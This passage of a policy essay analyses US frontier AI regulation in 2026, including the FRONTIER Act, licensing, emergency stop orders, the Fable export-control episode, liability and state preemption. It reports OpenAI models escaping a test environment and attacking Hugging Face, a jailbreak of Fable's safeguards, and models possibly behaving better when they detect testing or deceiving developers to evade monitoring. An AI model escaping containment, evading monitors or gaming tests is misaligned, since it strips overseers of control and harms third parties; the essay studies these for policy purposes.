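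He was writing about the June draft, which gave CAISI broad authority. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the Under Secretary's authority as "narrow". The bill requires three sets of rules within 180 days of becoming law: on safety frameworks, licensing auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, once studied 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average. Congress can set faster deadlines, but agencies often miss them, and this agency would be hiring its first employees at the same time.

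Violations of the reporting duties carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. The Under Secretary can't impose the penalty, so either the federal Attorney General or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports has to sue. State enforcement helps somewhat if the federal government would rather not act. But if the federal Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case stops while the federal one is pending, and a lenient federal settlement could end the matter.

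These penalties become large only when a violation lasts a long time. A year of non-compliance could cost $365 million, but a report filed ten days late would cost at most $10 million. The European maximum for a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover is €600 million, regardless of how long the violation lasts. The Commission can also set the fine itself, subject to review by the EU's courts.

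Most of these penalties are for missing or false paperwork. They help a regulator get accurate information, but they don't make a badly protected model any safer. Bullock complained that under the June draft a developer could hire an auditor, open its records, be told that its precautions were inadequate and perhaps not have to do anything about it.

### Reporting the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on 23 July that the incident had already prompted a bill that would let the government shut down risky models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. The bill has not become law, but the breach is a good test of its definition of a "critical safety incident".

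Four kinds of event qualify.

1. *Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them.* An attack on a company that stores weights might seem to fit. But a developer has to report only incidents involving its own frontier models. This part would apply if OpenAI's weights had been exposed, for instance because a model copied itself out, and a break-in at Hugging Face does not show that.
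2. *A catastrophic risk causes harm.* The bill sets the bar for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The breach came nowhere near that.
3. *The developer loses control of the model.* This fits best. A model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is doing something its developer tried to prevent. OpenAI could reply that it was able to switch the model off throughout, so it had lost containment but not control. The bill does not define "loss of control".
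4. *The model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring.* The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. Finding a hole in a test environment is not obviously deception. If the model had hidden its activity from OpenAI's monitoring, the case would be much stronger, unless the test was meant to bring out that behaviour.

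The model would also need to exceed the bill's compute threshold. An unreleased model can count, since the incident form includes a question about whether the company was using the model internally.

On the most natural reading, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The report would include the date, the reason the event qualified and whether the model was in internal use. OpenAI could correct it later.

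A second deadline applies if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then report it to the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Nothing known about the breach suggests such a risk.

Hugging Face would have had no duty to report, because it is not a frontier developer for these purposes. It could have reported through the confidential channel open to the public. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from everyone else. That seems a mistake, since the victim of a breach has its own logs and no reason to play the incident down.

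The July bill is considerably better on this point than what came before it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the June draft allowed 15 days for an ordinary incident, and that three of the four triggers in the new version require no harm. California's S.B. 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a breach like this one would probably not have qualified under that law. In Europe, the code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

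The public might have learned very little from the American report. The bill keeps incident reports confidential, limits access to officials who need them and shares them with state attorneys general who ask, although a supporter quoted in a July release from Rep. Trahan's office said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress, due from January 2028, would contain only anonymised totals. Confidentiality could keep others from learning how to repeat an attack, and companies may be franker in private. But aviation authorities publish useful accident reports some time after the event, and an AI regulator could do the same once a company had fixed the weakness.

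The bill also includes little on preventing another escape. A safety framework must cover protecting weights and responding to incidents, but not keeping a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add this requirement.

### Whether to build a new regulator now

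Bullock argues that Congress should start building an AI agency before it knows exactly what the agency will have to do, because an agency can't acquire the necessary staff and experience in a few months. On this view, AI could have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country may need demanding regulation, which only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to carry out.

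He cites the June order against Fable as evidence. The government seems to have been caught by surprise, and it used export controls that weren't designed for AI models. Whether or not the decision was right, officials would have had better options with established testing methods and a suitable legal power.

Many opponents of a new agency think existing ones can regulate AI. The FTC already pursues companies that deceive their customers, medical regulators examine medical software, and anyone harmed can sue. A Congressional Research Service report of July 2026, summarised by Legis1, leaves it to Congress to decide whether voluntary arrangements and existing powers are enough. They may be enough for AI in hospitals, banks and hiring if existing regulators get some extra staff, because a hospital regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI office would.

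The Hugging Face breach shows the limits of this approach. The main federal law against hacking targets people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI presumably did not intend the breach. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but no agency had the specific job of learning that a model had escaped, checking whether other companies' models could do the same and making developers fix the problem. General law mostly depends on someone having been harmed, so it may not cover a near miss.

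In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They find that proposals are often a poor fit for the harm that prompted them, or pursue conflicting goals. They also ask who in government would coordinate and enforce the rules, how to keep the rules from growing too broad, and what a regulator would measure when experts haven't agreed on the measurements. They argue that it is sometimes better to reform laws that have nothing to do with AI.

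A regulator for "AI" in general would do badly on these questions because it would have to deal with discrimination, privacy, accuracy and catastrophe at once, with no agreed measure for most of them. The FRONTIER Act's office does better because it covers a few companies and one class of harm. An incident report also requires less science than a safety certificate, since the developer has to describe something that has already happened. The office still has trouble with measurement, since "loss of control" is undefined, and its confidential reports are a fair example of conflicting goals.

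AI expertise is scarce in government. Stanford University's AI Index found that only about 0.7% of new North American AI PhDs took government jobs in 2021, while 65% went into industry. CAISI is losing people it can hardly spare. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and of Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. But the British institute hired more than 100 technical staff within about two years, so a government can recruit experts if it offers interesting work and decent pay.

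Much of this would depend on funding. At an assumed cost of $400,000 per expert, including overheads, the $100 million a year in the June draft would pay for 250 people if none of it went on computing. The $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor would pay for 25. With a few dozen covered companies at most, an office of 250 could assign several people to each and still have a testing team. The July bill creates duties immediately but specifies no funding and leaves the capacity for later, which weakens Bullock's argument as a reason to pass that particular text.

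The other common objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. AI has most of the conditions for it. There are only a few large companies, they employ most of the experts, and they are where an official would look for a better-paid job later. The FRONTIER Act sets detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the auditors it licenses but leaves the Under Secretary's own staff to general federal ethics law. Limits on staff moving straight to a regulated company would help, but they would also make recruitment harder.

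The industry still has influence if no regulator is created, however. A voluntary testing centre depends on developers for access to every model it tests, so it has to stay on good terms with them. An office with a legal right to the documents can challenge the companies without risking its access, provided it has staff who understand the documents.

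## Licences, tests before release and emergency stop orders

Under a pure disclosure law, a regulator that concluded from a developer's reports that a model was too dangerous to release could do little more than warn people. Stronger proposals give officials a say in the release. Some let a developer go ahead until officials object, while others require their approval first.

### From early access to a licence

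The weakest arrangement, voluntary early access to new models, is already in place. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design the scheme. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Some of these partners would run critical infrastructure, so they could repair their systems before attackers got the same tool.

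The developer can decline at every step. A model's ability to design pathogens does not affect whether the order covers it, and the order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence. But a government request can influence a developer even when no law requires it to comply. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't "optimal".

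OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law in early June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints it with a commentary on each provision. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and equipment. Its testers would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response. It could release the model even if the testers advised against it, or without the results if CAISI missed a legal deadline.

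Khan compares this to a government red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, with a disclosure rule attached. That may be enough for most risks, but publishing a warning doesn't stop a release, and a later lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. The deadline also makes the requirement weakest when the testers are busiest. Khan would give CAISI a limited extension when it is overloaded. As Khan notes, an advantage of the design is that no single official can keep a product from the public.

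Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had gone further in September 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

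The senators' bill would require developers to take part in testing, but not to pass. A company that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving a report that the model helps people build weapons. The testing was partly meant to gather evidence for a stronger law. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly with licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomes this plan and the bill's willingness to consider nationalisation in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. But a government store of every company's weights would be a very attractive target for thieves, and neither point addresses that risk.

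Anthropic's June 2026 framework comes closer to a licence. The company wants mandatory independent tests and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026), with fines that rise with repeated violations (The Next Web). Officials would still have to act to stop a model, whereas under a full licence, as in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the developer has to wait for permission.

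| Proposal | Developer's duty before release | If officials have not decided | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | None; early access is voluntary | Developer can release | Developer decides |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Undergo a CAISI evaluation | Developer can release after the deadline | Developer decides and publishes its response |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in testing and hand over materials | Developer can release if it has cooperated | Developer decides |
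| Anthropic's June framework | Undergo independent tests | Officials must act to stop a release | Government can block or delay release |
| Full licence | Obtain approval | Developer waits | Authority refuses |

### The comparison with medicines

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines. An American company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, based on evidence from trials that the company pays for. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted experts to write safety standards, developers to register and report to the government, and an authority to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of frontier models and even their training. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment and monitor the model afterwards.

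American drug law once worked like OpenAI's blueprint. A 1938 statute let a company start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children abroad and very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

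The new law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Others found that the number also fell in countries with different laws, so economists disagree about how much of the decline the law caused. Patients who go without a useful drug are much harder to identify than patients injured by a bad one, so cautious officials tend to worry more about the injured. An AI licensing authority would probably have the same bias.

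In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell find several weaknesses in the analogy between approving drugs and approving AI models. It is hard to define what an AI licence would cover because developers keep changing their models and other companies build products on top of them, whereas a drug is a fixed substance. Drug trials estimate how often particular side effects occur, but nobody can yet list the ways a frontier model might cause harm, let alone estimate the probability of each. The harm can also spread to people who never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell still don't rule out approval, and suggest that governments could learn from weaker kinds of regulation while researchers improve the tests.

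The limits of current tests seem to me the most serious difficulty. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that testers can learn a lot by attacking a model but still can't tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. A licence issued today would mean only that a model had passed the available tests, but many customers would take it to mean more.

### How often a test would block a safe model

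Suppose that 1 frontier model in 50 is dangerous enough to keep off the market. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test blocks 18 of the dangerous models and 49 of the safe ones, so the share of blocked models that are dangerous is:

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

Although the test sounds accurate, almost three-quarters of the blocked models are safe because dangerous models are rare. If 1 model in 5 were dangerous, the same test would block 180 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so about 82% of the blocked models would be dangerous.

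The test is still useful at the lower rate. It lets through 2 dangerous models instead of 20, and it delays about 2.7 safe models for each dangerous one it stops. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 2.7 times as much harm as holding up a safe one. An epidemic easily does that much more harm than a month's delay, but somewhat more fraud may not do that much more harm than permanently banning a safe model.

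Testing the blocked models a second time would reduce the total number of mistakes. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would clear about 47 of the 49 safe models and 2 of the 18 dangerous ones. About 87% of the models still blocked would then be dangerous, but the number of dangerous models released would rise from 2 to about 4. Real tests would make some of the same errors, so the improvement would be smaller. Even so, a failed first test better justifies further examination than a final refusal.

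Nobody knows the true percentages. The catch rate could be far below 90% if a developer trains its model to do well on a known test, or if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

### Delay, small companies and open weights

Delaying a model's release does harm beyond lost sales. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, so holding it back leaves some systems exposed for longer. The trusted partners in Executive Order 14409 are a sensible way to reduce this harm. Developers also update their models often, and requiring a new licence for every update could make safety improvements wait for approval alongside new products. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

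A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The rules could have that effect whatever Anthropic intended. If a review cost $10 million, it would add about 7% to the $140 million chip cost of a training run at the 10^26 threshold, but only 0.1% to the spending of a developer with a $10 billion budget. Khan calls such requirements a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier tier and notes that the effect depends on the threshold and on who pays. Fees that rise with revenue would help smaller developers, but would not shorten the wait for a review.

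Tests before release are harder to pass for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and block customers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can train the safeguards away. It therefore makes sense to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, so the same model could pass if it were hosted but fail if its weights were published.

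The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so open-weight developers would have to take part in its tests. That is reasonable, since nobody can intervene after release. But an American licence would not stop people from downloading a foreign model, and university researchers who need access to weights would lose more than large companies would. These are good reasons to set the threshold high and to judge an open-weight model by how much it adds to what people can already download.

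A check at release also comes too late for some accidents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not yet gone on sale when it broke out of its test environment in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Drug law handles a similar problem with a separate check before human trials. The company must notify the FDA and wait 30 days, and the FDA can stop the trial. An AI law could likewise require a check before a developer gives a new model access to the developer's own networks or lets it do research unsupervised. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly covers this stage. Its duty to take part in testing can begin with a training run, but its ban applies only to release outside the company.

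### The export-control order on Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government stopped a model without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had first offered Mythos to selected users, then released Fable 5 to the public with the same underlying abilities but more safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

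*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order when the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

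Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) denies any such danger. It says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had revealed a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

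Both accounts could be partly true. A demonstration that finds only minor flaws can still reveal a gap that a skilled attacker would use to do more harm. But the letter gave no details of the danger, so the public could not tell how much of each account was true.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce can tell a company by confidential letter that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department uses such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but it covered all foreign nationals except lawful US residents.

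Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt exports anything. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Fable's users see only its replies, never its weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a rival with enough replies can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay doubts this argument, because the same rules do not treat releasing finished software as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software. Rozenshtein, who considers the legal framework at least plausible, notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. That suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

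The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. That week the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Fable returned the next day. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls.

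Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models before release. In effect, it had accepted a private licence with conditions, four weeks after an executive order disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licences. The episode showed that officials could take a hosted model offline in an evening. It also showed how much a company depends on the administration's goodwill when no statute specifies what counts as dangerous or when an order must end.

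### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The potential catastrophe must pass the bill's usual threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It must also result from the model helping somebody develop or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

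An order would go through four stages.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request, show the developer the information behind the order, and prove that there is adequate evidence for it.
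3. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order remains in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

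Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so ignoring a provisional order for its full 45 days could cost up to $450 million. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order can apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard is missing, so the Secretary can restrict a dangerous function without withdrawing the whole model. It covers altered versions and, by default, new models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which prevents developers from using distillation to evade it. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it doesn't apply to strangers who have already downloaded the weights.

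"Imminent" is weaker here than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge might well demand a more urgent threat. By then, the developer would have lost several weeks of business.

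Developers have a stronger complaint about the first 45 days. No court can review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order follows, so a Secretary who let the provisional order lapse would never have to defend its evidence in court. The bill does prevent a second order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time in this industry, and the official who runs the hearing works for the person who issued the order. Review by a judge, perhaps within two weeks, would fix this without leaving the model running in the meantime.

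The bill also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final finding only if the department has published methods that bear on it, so a Secretary who publishes none avoids the requirement. Congress should make publication compulsory, because developers need to know in advance what would trigger an order.

The FRONTIER Act would make emergency stop orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, Anthropic could have had a court set aside a letter like the one of 12 June if the government had cited such a risk as its reason. If officials had cited another reason, such as foreign espionage, the parties would have had to argue about the real motive. The formal process would not necessarily have been quicker, since the export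 controls lasted 18 days and a hearing under the bill could take until day 40.

### Asking a judge first

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 has similar thresholds for harm and also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it would reverse the order of events by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

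Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. He argues that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it also limits what states and their courts can do.

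Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Two days after its June framework asked for the government to have the power to block releases, the Fable order showed the company how officials might use that power. A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state law.

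Federal judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours in other kinds of case, so requiring a court order need not mean months of delay. While experts argue about the danger, the FRONTIER Act keeps the model off, so a mistake harms the developer and its users, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves it on and puts the public at risk. For a danger on the scale these bills describe, the FRONTIER Act's arrangement is better, with early review by a judge to limit abuse. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

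The SAFE AI Act outline of November 2026 also includes an emergency power. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as "targeted" authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and promises due process. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the legal text. "Immediate" sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act's definition, but "serious" might allow action against harms well below 50 deaths.

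All these orders assume that a developer can switch its model off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. An opinion piece in CyberScoop counters that the problem of unpredictable agents isn't so simple to fix. A switch cannot stop a copy running on somebody else's computer, but it is a reasonable minimum for models on the developer's own servers.

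### Liability after harm

A government could instead let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares this approach with setting safety rules in advance and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

Liability works better than licensing when companies know more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows. Frontier developers usually know more about their models than officials do. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where something goes wrong, while a licensing authority has to examine every model.

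Rules set in advance work better than liability after the fact when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026 according to Bove, could pay for a much larger accident than a start-up could. But its value might collapse after a disaster, when it would have to pay the claims.

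Shavell's remaining condition is the chance that nobody successfully sues. If an unknown attacker uses an open-weight model to design a pathogen, the victims may never find out which model was used, and they would struggle to prove that the attack would have failed without it. By contrast, a bank that loses money because an AI agent made unauthorised payments knows whom to sue, can show its losses and will probably find a defendant able to pay.

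For ordinary commercial harm, liability seems adequate, and a licence would add delay for little benefit. Catastrophic harm, however, meets both of Shavell's conditions for acting in advance. Developers still know more than officials do, which is a reason to make developers produce the evidence and explain it. Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is often best, since officials will miss some dangers and courts will fail to make some companies pay.

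Combining regulation with liability raises the question of whether a company that followed the rules can still be sued. Anthropic's June framework (2026) says that compliance should not itself give immunity or even a presumption against liability, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket protection for severe harms. Khan points out that OpenAI does not specify details such as who can sue and what standard of care applies. A sensible rule would let a court treat a passed test as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence, especially if the developer knew about a danger that the test missed.

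## National rules and state rules

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are called preemption. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models, so states can regulate developers that offer models to their residents, including developers based elsewhere.

Supporters of a federal AI regulator have had to accept preemption of state AI laws. Obernolte supported the ten-year moratorium of 2025, which would have replaced those laws with almost nothing. According to Bullock, Obernolte then spent months trying to find a Democrat who would sign on to a preemption bill. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, accepting limits on the states in exchange for new federal duties for developers. Whether the United States gets a regulator may depend on whether enough members of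 both parties will accept some version of that deal.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have laws on frontier models, but only California's S.B. 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The Illinois law's disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

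| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
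| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. All three also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as an incident in Illinois only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have gone unreported there, as in California.

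The Illinois audit, described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), is the main difference. The auditor sees unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and explains any material deviation. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is an obvious weakness, although it can't make payment depend on the result. Illinois can also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

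The first year of California's law has mostly shown how little a company can publish and still comply, as xAI does. An attorney general can readily prove that a framework is missing or that a company broke a specific promise, but it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague one. The fines are also small for companies this large. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a state might be able to penalise several violations on the same day.

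Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that writing existing industry practice into law makes competition fairer, because companies can no longer save money by publishing nothing. Mandated transparency also has support on the right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

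### From the moratorium to a federal minimum

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposed moratorium from a budget bill, even after negotiators had shortened it to five years. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an order of 11 December, he created the task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. He also asked White House advisers to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

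An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state laws remained. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

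The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Development covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. States could still have enforced general laws and regulated what happens after deployment.

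It was unclear exactly which laws this would freeze. Trahan's office said in a document quoted by Roll Call that the three frontier laws would be "federalized", while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk to slaughter, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

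The July text of the FRONTIER Act replaced the general ban with one limited to three subjects. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for businesses that use AI, and control over what their own agencies buy. Their whistleblower protections would also survive, because they fall outside the three subjects.

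The narrower July clause has no end date, so states would have lost authority over that area until Congress changed the law, whereas the June version would have taken away their authority over a wider area for three years.

The bill doesn't define "new." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, but a state could argue that an obligation already in force isn't new. The part on incident reports covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, while only developers of models above 10^26 FLOP would have to report anything to the federal government. A state might therefore be unable to require reports from developers of smaller models, who would have no federal duty to report.

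The proposals of November 2026 would set minimum federal rules and let states add stricter ones. In a statement from her office, Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act outline "a floor – not a ceiling." Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place.

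### What would happen to the Illinois audit

The annual audit in Illinois would have had a different future under each version.

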